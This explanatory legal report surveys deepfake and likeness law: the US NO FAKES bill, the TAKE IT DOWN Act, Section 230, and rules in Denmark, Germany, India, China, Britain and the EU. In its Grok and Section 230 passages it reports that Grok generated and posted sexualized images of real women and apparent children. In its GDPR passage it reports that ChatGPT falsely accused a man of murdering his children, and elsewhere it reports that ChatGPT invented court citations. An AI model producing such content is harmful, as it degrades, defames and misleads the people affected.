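The right would pass to the heirs for ten years after death. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total, by registering with the Copyright Office and showing recent authorized public use. The committee made renewal easy for entertainers' families by counting the commercial availability of an old film or recording as use. Families of people who left no such work would normally lose the right after ten years. Estates of people who died ten or more years before the bill becomes law could also register, within 90 days of its taking effect, if they can show use in the preceding two years. Presley's estate could keep the right until 2047 this way.

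### What the bill would forbid

The bill targets making an unauthorized digital replica available to the public and supplying a product or service built to produce such replicas. It would not prohibit creating a replica and keeping it private, so it doesn't address the philosopher's case of a pornographic deepfake that nobody else ever sees.

The bill's rule on tools is narrower than Tennessee's. It covers products that are primarily designed to replicate one or more "specifically identified" people without authorization, that have little other commercial use, or that a company markets for that purpose. Otherwise the bill protects toolmakers from liability for what their users publish. This probably makes the bill easier for AI companies to support. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) lists OpenAI, IBM, YouTube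 and TikTok among the endorsers.

It's less clear how the bill would apply to xAI. Grok can make pictures of anyone, so it isn't designed to replicate specifically identified people. But Grok itself allegedly posted the images of Amani Al-Khatahtbeh on X, so she could argue that xAI was publishing replicas rather than just supplying a tool. The bill was not written with chatbots that post in mind, and a court would have to decide whether xAI or the user who requested the images had published them.

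An ordinary defendant is liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. The committee also protected people who accidentally produce a lookalike of someone who isn't publicly known or whose likeness has no commercial value.

The bill excludes several kinds of use:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the subject
- documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
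- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for any of these

None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. A label disclosing that the replica is AI-generated or unauthorized is not a defense either. The bill would therefore help a woman even if nobody believes the fake image of her is real. A label may still help a defendant indirectly, by making it obvious that a video is a parody.

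Only the documentary exclusion depends on whether the work creates a false impression. A campaign that clones an opponent's voice for an attack advertisement could therefore claim that the advertisement is criticism, even if it fools many listeners. If the advertisement fabricated a confession, the opponent would reply that it isn't "bona fide" criticism, a standard the bill sets but does not define.

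### Notice and counter-notice

A target would usually start by sending a notice to the host. She must identify herself and the material, say where to find it, and state that she believes in good faith that it is unauthorized and that none of the exclusions applies. The host must then remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". A site that mainly carries users' uploads must also remove later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the reported file. The bill imposes no other duty to look for replicas.

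Under the bill, X would risk liability if it responded to a valid notice by hiding the images only from the person who reported them, as Al-Khatahtbeh alleges it did with her reports. Hosts also couldn't rely on Section 230, because the bill's text classifies it as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 immunity doesn't cover claims under those laws.

The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, but this takes much more effort. The poster has to sign it by hand before a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, give an address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host passes a copy to the target. If the target doesn't sue, the host may put the material back after at least 14 days.

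The bill doesn't require the host to restore the content at that point, although Donaldson (2026) writes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that it "is restored". The bill applies these steps only if the host "opts to" put the material back, so a host can ignore every counter-notice. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that the procedure is modelled on, gives hosts more reason to restore material, because a host that refuses can lose its protection against a suit by the user.

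Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as a knowingly false statement. But a complainant who honestly believes that a cartoonish deepfake isn't parody would owe nothing, however unreasonable her belief.

A target can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders a host to identify the person who posted a replica. She must submit a copy of her notice and a sworn statement of her purpose, but no judge has to assess whether her claim has merit. The subpoena would help with one of the most common practical problems in these cases, the maker's anonymity, but it would equally help a politician identify someone who is mocking him.

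### What a winner would get

The target can choose her actual damages plus the defendant's remaining profits, or a fixed sum, whichever is greater.

| Defendant | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

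These sums apply to published replicas, and the bill sets similar sums for tools it forbids. A judge can also issue an injunction and, for willful violations, add punitive damages. A target who wins recovers reasonable attorney's fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the target sued in bad faith. The target has three years after discovering the violation to sue, compared with one year under New York's publicity law. Record companies can sue over replicas of their artists, as they can in Tennessee.

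For an unknown person this is a big improvement on California's $750. But $5,000 from an individual is small compared with the cost of a federal lawsuit, so the guarantee of attorney's fees probably matters more, if the defendant can pay. The sum is also per work, so an individual owes the same $5,000 whether the video gets ten views or ten million, unless the target can prove larger losses or profits.

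### What would happen to state law

The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, with large exceptions. State statutes and court-made rights on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025 would survive, as would state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. California's and Illinois's replica laws took effect the day before that date, which was probably chosen to preserve them. Donaldson notes that the ELVIS Act would also survive. New York strengthened its consent rule for replicas of dead people in December 2025, after the cutoff, so that change might not survive.

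Targets would therefore keep their existing rights and gain a federal one, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, complained, among other things, that the bill doesn't deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised.

### The free-speech objection

A California case shows how courts may react when a deepfake law covers satire and political argument. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, which Kohls challenged in court.

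In Kohls v. Bonta, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The law banned materially deceptive election content for months around an election and required a label on parody in text as large as the largest other text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that it was the least restrictive way to protect elections. Mendez thought it would be less restrictive to answer false speech with more speech and rely on existing claims such as defamation. He struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230.

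In January 2025, in another case that Kohls had joined, a federal judge in Minnesota refused for procedural reasons to suspend the state's election deepfake law. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. She also excluded the declaration of the state's expert on deepfakes and misinformation because ChatGPT had invented some of its citations.

Replica laws are easier to defend than California's election law. That law let anyone who received a deceptive video sue, whereas a replica claim belongs to the person depicted or to someone who has acquired rights from her. In Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting (1977), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. Supporters of replica rights can argue that a voice clone takes a performer's livelihood in the same way. The argument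 is weaker for a politician, who doesn't earn a living from performances that a parody might replace.

The bill's critics worry more about its removal procedure than about eventual court rulings. According to CyberScoop, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the R Street think tank and others told the committee that the bill would create a "heckler's veto". Public figures could flood hosts with complaints about content they dislike, and hosts would have a strong incentive to comply and, in EFF's words, "remove content first and ask questions later". *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), also from EFF, argues that the bill adds another layer of censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms.

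A rough calculation supports this criticism. Suppose a host's lawyer thinks a reported video is 90% likely to be protected satire. Leaving it up carries a 10% chance of owing $25,000, an expected cost of $2,500 plus legal fees. Taking it down costs almost nothing, since the bill has no penalty for removing lawful speech and few videos earn a host anywhere near $2,500. The bill limits a host's liability to actual damages if the host reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed a replica was satire, which is usually harder to judge.

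An earlier letter, published by CDT (2025), made two further objections to the previous version. First, complainants' good-faith review didn't have to be objectively reasonable, which is still true. Second, the procedure never considered users' First Amendment rights. The 2026 counter-notice partly addresses the second objection, but I doubt many anonymous satirists will use it, because they would have to visit a notary and give their address to the person they mocked.

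The coalition's best-known example is less convincing. It told the committee that posting a 2023 AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket would be illegal until nearly 2100. Francis died in 2025, so protection could last until 2095, the 70-year maximum, but only if the rights holders kept renewing it. The image may also count as satire, since people shared it because it was funny, although many of them thought it was real.

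Several senators shared some of these concerns at the June vote. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, warned that the bill could "inadvertently chill free speech", and that Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt also had reservations. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the new version was much improved but wanted obligations better suited to music services, game developers and platforms of different sizes. The committee still approved the bill by voice vote.

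Coons replied that parody, satire, documentaries, biopics and newscasts "are all protected", and pointed to the counter-notice and the exemptions for research libraries and archives. On the Senate floor in September, Blackburn argued that the bill targeted online scams that would clearly be illegal offline.

Coons is right about what a defendant could argue in court, but most disputes would end when the host removes the material. Congress could fix much of this without weakening the target's rights. It could protect hosts that reasonably judge a replica to be satire or news, require them to restore material after an unanswered counter-notice, and drop the notarization requirement. It could also have a judge review requests to unmask anonymous speakers.

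### Where the bill stands

The committee sent the amended bill to the full Senate on June 24, 2026. On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz did. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he questioned whether it might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. He offered to work with Blackburn on the bill, and pointed out that the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress was his own, on the publication of nonconsensual sexual images. Coons said no AI-related bill was more ready to pass than NO FAKES.

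As far as public reports show, neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and after that the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Even if it passed before then, it would take effect 180 days later and wouldn't cover anything done before it became law.

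## Likeness law in Europe, India and China

Denmark, like the United States, has a bill on digital replicas that hasn't become law. Germany, India and China rely on broader rights over a person's identity, and judges in all three have applied them to AI imitations. These rights let the target bring a claim herself, though criminal penalties and official rulings on truth are still among the most common ways to regulate false content online, according to Abbas and colleagues. Britain has no general right over a person's identity.

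### Denmark's copyright bill

In June 2025 nine Danish political parties agreed to protect everyone against the sharing of realistic digital imitations, and the government chose to do this through copyright law. Section 73a of its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* forbids anyone to make a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as her appearance or voice, available to the public without her consent. She doesn't have to be famous or Danish, and the protection lasts until 50 years after the year of her death. A separate section gives performers and artists from the European Economic Area the same control over imitations of their performances.

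Section 73a would apply whatever the user's purpose, so it would cover a fake confession by an unknown shop assistant as well as a cloned film star in an advertisement. It doesn't cover a deepfake that its maker keeps private. It also doesn't help a newspaper or a misquoted professor, because nobody has imitated a physical characteristic.

The Danish draft allows imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody or social criticism, and it borrows copyright's exceptions for news reporting. But satire loses this protection if it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The Danish think tank Justitia objected that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation", according to a written question to the culture minister, Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del Spørgsmål 29*. The government's notes list reputation among the essential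 interests, which adds to the problem because satirists usually want to lower somebody's reputation.

The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has been a target herself. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that someone turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found this intrusive even if the word "satire" appeared at the end. She concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

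Under the bill, most people could have an imitation removed but couldn't claim compensation. A court could order an infringer to recall or destroy the imitation, or to take it off the site hosting it. The draft adds the performers' section to the Copyright Act's rule on compensation but leaves out section 73a. Axelsson's *Owning the Self* described the original proposal as letting people claim compensation even without reputational harm, which now seems to overstate what anyone but a performer could claim. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* notes that violations wouldn't be crimes under the Copyright Act, and that the injured person has to pursue the case herself.

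Denmark's Criminal Code already provides for a fine or up to six months in prison for anyone who uses another person's name or picture to impersonate her improperly, or who shares material that improperly manipulates her appearance. But the target usually has to bring the prosecution, and the judge has to decide what was improper. The new rule depends mainly on whether she consented, which a platform's staff can judge more easily. The bill takes this approach because the government mainly wants to trigger platforms' duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to deal with illegal content. The Danish culture ministry warned that content removed in Denmark could remain visible in other countries.

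Some copyright scholars dislike the use of copyright law for this purpose. According to Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), Bernt Hugenholtz called the plan the right idea in the "wrong legal framework". In the same document, a member of parliament asked why a law against sharing belongs in a statute that normally promotes sharing through licences and payment. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) also examine the choice critically in *Copyright or personality rights?*. One practical concern is that broad licences are common in copyright law. Section 73a sets no limit on how long a person's consent can last or how vague it can be, whereas the NO FAKES bill in the United States would cap licences at ten years.

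Denmark promoted its approach while it held the presidency of the EU Council in late 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), but its own law missed the draft's start date of July 1, 2026. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) records that the European Commission sent comments on the draft in February. Stampe introduced the bill on October 8 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, so it was not in force in early December. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the exception for satire and the limit on dangerous misinformation.

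### Germany and the voice of Bruce Willis

In 1898 two photographers got into the room where Otto von Bismarck lay dead and photographed him. The scandal led to a 1907 German law, still in force, that prohibits distributing a person's picture without their consent, with exceptions for matters such as current events. German judges later derived a general right of personality from the constitution, and it includes a right to one's own voice.

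Manfred Lehmann dubs Bruce Willis's films into German. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos. The YouTuber argued that he had the right to use the AI voice because he had bought it, particularly for satire, according to The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025).

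A Berlin court ruled for Lehmann on August 20, 2025. In a copy of the judgment published by PPC Land (2025), the judges accepted that the recording wasn't literally Lehmann's voice, but said this made no more difference than it would with a human impersonator, because a considerable part of the audience would connect the narration with him. Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator (Regional Court Berlin II)* reports that the court rejected the defences of art, free speech and satire.

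The court ordered the YouTuber to stop and to pay €4,000, according to PPC Land's *German court rules AI voice cloning violates personality rights*. Härting's *Voice clones by AI in court* explains that this was a licence fee under the law of unjust enrichment, which makes a defendant pay for something he took without permission. Lehmann therefore didn't have to prove that he had lost work or that anyone thought less of him. The YouTuber's purchase didn't protect him, so customers of companies like Lovo may face the same risk.

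Dittl and Arndt note in *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence* that misuse of a voice can affect private people as well as public figures. Private people would find it harder to collect money, because a court can estimate what a well-known dubbing actor charges, but a shop assistant has no usual fee, and German courts award money for hurt feelings only when the violation is serious. Audiences are also less likely to recognize a private person's voice, although for a picture it is enough that acquaintances recognize the person. A small claim can still be worth bringing, because the losing side in Germany normally pays the winner's legal costs at fixed rates.

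### India's orders for film stars

India has no statute on likeness. Its judges have derived "personality rights" from the constitutional right to privacy and the law of passing off. Under these rights, a film star can often get an interim injunction within days, before the defendants have responded.

The actor Aishwarya Rai Bachchan obtained an order from the Delhi High Court on September 9, 2025. She had complained of unauthorized merchandise and AI-generated intimate images, among other things. Justice Tejas Karia gave Google 72 hours to take down the web addresses she had listed and ordered it to give the court the details it held about the people behind them. He also told two government departments to have the addresses blocked. Her husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, got a similar order the next day. Reuters reported that the two orders covered 518 links and posts.

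These orders solve two problems that block many American targets. The star can sue without knowing who made the fake, because Indian courts accept suits against unknown defendants, and the platform must act before the case has really begun. In the same filings, the Bachchans challenged YouTube's arrangements for letting AI companies train on its videos.

Critics usually object that judges hear only one side and then forbid too much. In 2023 the actor Anil Kapoor won an order protecting his name, voice, manner of speaking and even his catchphrase "jhakaas", roughly "fantastic". A fan who posts a joke with that word cannot know in advance whether she is breaking an order issued in a case she never heard of. She can ask the court to change the order, but few people will hire a lawyer in Delhi to keep a meme online.

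Some Delhi judges have been more careful. In a 2023 case about digital player cards for fantasy sports, Justice Amit Bansal held that people may use celebrities' identities in satire, news, art and scholarship. In 2024 Justice Sanjeev Narula declined to order the removal of a YouTuber's comic video about the actor Jackie Shroff without hearing from the YouTuber first. In November 2025 a judge hearing the actor Ajay Devgn's case told future claimants to complain to the platforms before coming to court.

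Private people get much less protection. In a 2012 ruling over a jewellery advertisement that featured Amitabh and Jaya Bachchan, the Delhi High Court described the right as one that belongs to celebrities. A woman who isn't famous can still rely on privacy and criminal law if she appears in a sexual deepfake, but these quick, sweeping orders have gone overwhelmingly to famous people who can afford senior lawyers.

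### China and the voice actor called Yin

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, gives every individual a right over her likeness. It defines a likeness by whether people can identify her from it, and expressly forbids forging one with information technology. The older law banned using a person's picture only if the use was for profit, and the Code dropped that condition. Article 1023 applies the same protection to voices as far as it can be applied to them.

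The Beijing Internet Court first applied the article to an AI voice on April 23, 2024. The claimant, whom the court identified only by the surname Yin, had recorded audiobooks for a media company. That company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company, which trained a text-to-speech product on one of them. Yin found strangers using her voice in videos and traced the voice to an app whose operator had bought access to the product.

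The judges asked whether the general public, or people in the relevant field, could identify Yin from the tone, intonation and pronunciation of the AI voice, and found that they could. They also held that owning the copyright in a recording doesn't give the owner permission to clone the speaker's voice. The media company and the software company had to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000 at the time. The app's operator had to apologize but owed no damages, because it had bought the voice through an apparently legitimate supplier and wasn't at fault.

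Yin's case resembles that of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors suing Lovo in New York, but she got a judgment in the time it took them to reach a motion to dismiss. She was also awarded far more than Lehmann. However, the Berlin court made the person who used the clone pay, while the Beijing court did not make an innocent buyer pay. That difference matters if the supplier has vanished or is in another country.

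Yin was a working professional, not a star, so a claimant clearly does not need to be famous. An ordinary person would still have to show that people can identify her from the fake, which is easier with a face than with a voice that only her family would recognize.

### Britain and passing off

British courts have refused to create a general right to control one's image. A target who wants to stop a commercial fake usually has to sue for passing off, a judge-made claim that protects business goodwill. She must prove that she has goodwill, that the defendant misrepresented his goods or services as hers or as approved by her, and that this damaged her. A business can also use the claim, even without registered trade marks like those Getty relied on in London.

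In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a passing-off claim against a radio station that had doctored a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he appeared to be holding a radio with the station's name on it. The Court of Appeal later raised his damages from £2,000 to £25,000, which was what he would have charged for an endorsement. Rihanna won against Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, because she had worked with the shop before and fans were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The judges stressed that selling a celebrity's picture isn't unlawful in itself. So a clear label saying "AI imitation, not approved by the singer" would probably defeat a passing-off claim.

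The law on voices is less certain. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim failed to get an interim injunction against Heinz, which had used a sound-alike in a television advertisement, though the judge thought it would be a grave defect in the law if a company could do this for profit without consent.

Legal claims are weakest when a fake deceives nobody. In Charleston v News Group Newspapers (1995), a newspaper had printed the faces of two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* on the bodies of people in pornographic poses. The article explained that the pictures came from a computer game and that the actors hadn't agreed to them. The House of Lords rejected their libel claim because anyone who read the whole article would understand this. Sharing such a picture without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since 2024, but that law doesn't give people a general right over the use of their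 faces.

In a December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, the UK government asked whether existing law dealt adequately with digital replicas. It still hadn't legislated for a personality right at the end of November 2026, when about 5,000 members of the actors' union Equity wrote to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to demand one. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) lists Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman among the signatories.

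The letter calls for rights over "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" for everyone, including politicians and members of the public. Including mannerisms makes the proposal broad, because they are close to style, and a comedian who borrows an actor's walk might need a defence. But the letter also narrows the right by describing it as a right to stop "malicious" replicas. A company that clones an actor's voice to save money could argue that it bears her no malice. The Danish draft avoids that argument because its test is consent alone.

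### Labels and data protection in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Under it, people and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and developers must mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect. A compromise that EU negotiators reached in May gave developers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them.

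The disclosure duty does little for the target. She can complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but none of the money goes to her. The duty also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which covers most people who make a fake to humiliate someone they know. A truthful label doesn't determine whether an unauthorized deepfake is lawful. In the experiments on labelled fakes, many viewers still held the video against the person in it.

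The EU is treating sexual deepfakes more strictly. Kammer (2026), in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported in June that the European Parliament had voted to ban AI applications that produce them. The May compromise gave companies until December 2, 2026 to comply. Here too, companies bear the duty and authorities enforce it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the target a claim of her own. It treats a recognizable picture or recording of a living person as personal data, so anyone who uses it needs a legal basis. She can ask for erasure, complain to a regulator without paying for a lawyer, and sue for financial loss or distress, which she has to prove. Purely personal or household activity is exempt, but posting publicly online normally isn't. Journalists and artists have wide exceptions.

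A data protection claim can be powerful against a website that hosts the material. A user of a Romanian website posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. On December 2, 2025, the EU's highest court held that the site was responsible for her data and should have checked before publication that the person placing such a sensitive advertisement was the woman shown or had her consent. It is unsettled how far the ruling extends to social networks.

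Unlike the Danish bill, the GDPR also covers false statements about a person. ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection regulator that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate. Holmen didn't have to show that OpenAI knew the story was false. Companies and newspapers can't use the GDPR this way, because it protects only individuals.

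It is less clear whether a cloned voice counts as biometric data, which has extra protection. *Gutachterliche Ueberpruefung des Gutachtens von Spitit Legal* (Wandtke, 2026), a legal opinion on the website of the German actors' union BFFS, treats the human voice as biometric data. But the extra protection applies only when somebody processes the data to identify a person, and a company that clones a voice already knows whose it is. The classification may not matter much, since an ordinary claim for use without a legal basis is often enough.

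In China, data protection law can help when a likeness claim fails. In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court considered a face-swapping app that had used women's videos as templates and replaced their faces with its customers'. The judges found no violation of the women's likeness rights, because viewers could no longer recognize them, but held that the app had unlawfully processed their personal information.

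### What a private person can use

| | Must the target be well known? | Does it cover fakes that sell nothing? | What she can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (bill) | No | Yes | Removal, plus compensation for performers |
| Germany | No for pictures, unsettled for voices | Yes | A ban and a licence fee, with more for serious violations |
| India | In practice, yes | Yes | Fast removal and the uploader's details |
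| China | No, if people can identify her | Yes | A ban, an apology and damages |
| Britain (passing off) | Yes, enough to have goodwill | Rarely | An injunction, and damages or profits |
| EU data protection | No | Yes, outside private use | Erasure, and compensation for proven damage |

Passing off and the Indian injunctions mainly protect famous people. The GDPR is probably the best existing tool for a European who isn't famous, because a complaint to a regulator is free and she doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the fake. Regulators can be slow, though, and a fake does most of its damage in the first few days.

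The Danish rule could be faster, since a person could cite it in a notice to the platform without going to court. Its success will depend on how readily platforms accept the notices. A user whose satire is removed by mistake would need an equally quick way to restore it. Removal alone isn't enough for somebody who has lost a job over a fake. A German or Chinese court can award her money, but only after she has found the person who made or shared the fake, or a company that is responsible.

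## What developers and hosts must remove, and what they choose to remove

A target can usually identify the host of a fake, even when she can't find the person who made it. In the United States, Section 230 usually prevents her from suing the host. Since May 2026, hosts have had to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request. Hosts decide for themselves whether to remove most other fakes.

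### Section 230 and the claims that survive it

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted ads on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The ads listed "Ken" as the contact and gave the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who lived in Seattle and knew nothing about the ads. He got death threats, and at one point his phone rang about every two minutes.

Section 230, which Congress passed the next year, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company that the messages were fake. The judges feared that hosts at risk of a lawsuit after every complaint would delete whatever people complained about. Other courts followed, so defamation and false light claims over a user's fake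 normally fail against the host, though the target can still sue the user.

Section 230 doesn't affect "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so it doesn't block federal trademark and copyright claims. Courts disagree about whether this exception also covers the right of publicity, which comes from state law. In Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that allegedly copied its pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judges thought online services couldn't manage if their immunity varied from state to state.

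The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a case about Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter. Someone had photographed her in a convenience store without her knowledge, and the picture appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating app. Two of the three judges held that "any law" includes state law. Facebook argued that Congress had wanted to spare online services a patchwork of state rules. The majority replied that Congress had also wanted a free market online, and that markets depend on property rights, which mostly come from state law.

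The ruling in Hepp's favor covers only her claim under Pennsylvania's publicity statute and leaves the state's common-law claim open, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021). The judges also dropped Reddit and Imgur from the case because nothing those companies did in Pennsylvania was connected with the misuse of her picture.

The Third Circuit's reading fits the words of the statute better, but the Ninth Circuit's practical concern has become more serious since 2007, as Tennessee, Illinois and other states have passed replica laws. For now, a person whose face appears in a Facebook advertisement may be able to sue Facebook under state publicity law in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. The NO FAKES bill would settle the question for digital replicas.

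### When the company's own model made the fake

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information from "another" provider. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service may therefore be unprotected when its own chatbot writes the false accusation or draws the picture.

In Herrick v. Grindr (2019), a man's ex-boyfriend had set up fake profiles of him on the dating app, and the profiles sent about 1,100 strangers to his home and workplace looking for sex. The man's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, argued that Grindr was a defective product. The courts held that Section 230 protected Grindr because the ex-boyfriend had written the profiles. Goldberg now represents Ashley St. Clair in a lawsuit against xAI. The Verge quotes the complaint's response to a Section 230 defense: "Material generated and published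 by Grok is xAI's own creation."

The developer's best reply is that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and the model only carried it out. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service keeps its immunity when it offers neutral tools, and loses it when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A user who asks Grok to undress a woman has chosen the unlawful part, but Grok draws a body that is in neither the photograph nor the request, which is more than a neutral tool like a word processor does. Mrs Justice Smith's finding that Stability, not its users, was responsible for Getty's watermarks helps targets less here, because nobody had asked for a watermark.

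Section 230 immunity looks weakest when a chatbot invents a crime that no user mentioned. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover generative AI, though their opinion doesn't bind judges. OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's lawsuit without relying on Section 230. No federal appeals court seems to have decided whether the law covers generative AI. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, says a suit by three Tennessee teenagers against xAI might answer that question.

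Losing immunity would not make a developer liable. The target would still have to prove defamation, a defective product or some other wrong.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or realistically faked intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the Act lists reputational harm as one kind that counts. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child.

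The second part of the Act, which took effect on May 19, 2026, applies to hosts. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), it covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content. The target, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication. The host must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

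The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule and can seek $53,088 for each violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 of them could owe $5.3 million. None of that money would go to the targets, who can't sue a platform under the Act. The FTC (2026) has opened a website for complaints and suggests that platforms give every request a tracking number. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC has also sent companies warning letters.

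The removal rule has some large gaps for AI images:

- It covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake of a woman in a bikini is usually outside it. So is a picture in which Grok removed Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's hijab and nothing else.
- A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real picture. A host might argue that a prominent label takes a fake outside the Act, which would leave a woman without protection against an openly fake image.
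- Hosts have to look only for identical copies. Another user can generate a new picture from the same photograph in seconds, and the target then needs to send another request.

Civil liberties groups object that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, like the NO FAKES bill, will lead hosts to remove lawful material. The Act doesn't require hosts to tell the person who posted an image or to consider a reply, whereas the NO FAKES bill at least has a counter-notice. The Act also has no specific penalty for a false request, and it protects hosts that remove lawful material in good faith. Checking consent within two days is also difficult. Adult performers who publish their own work and news organizations that report on nudity at a protest are obvious targets for false requests. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Critics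 took this as a sign that officials might press hosts to remove criticism.

The risk of wrongful removal seems smaller here than under the NO FAKES bill, since political satire rarely includes realistic nudity. Congress could reduce it further by penalizing people who knowingly file false requests and by letting posters reply after a platform removes their image.

### Grok and the lawsuits that followed

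In late 2025, X built Grok's image editor into the social network, which let users reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for a sexualized version. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days around the new year, including 23,000 of apparent children. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI on behalf of children, cites this estimate.

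Those numbers are clearly very large, but they are estimates. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, of which roughly 100 appeared to show sexualized children, and it counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualized. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, which is a firmer claim than this kind of estimate supports.

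The company later limited some of Grok's image features on X to paying users. Virginia alleges that people could still make abusive images afterwards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies formerly called xAI on November 23, 2026. SpaceX now owns the former xAI companies and has renamed them SpaceX Super Intelligence.

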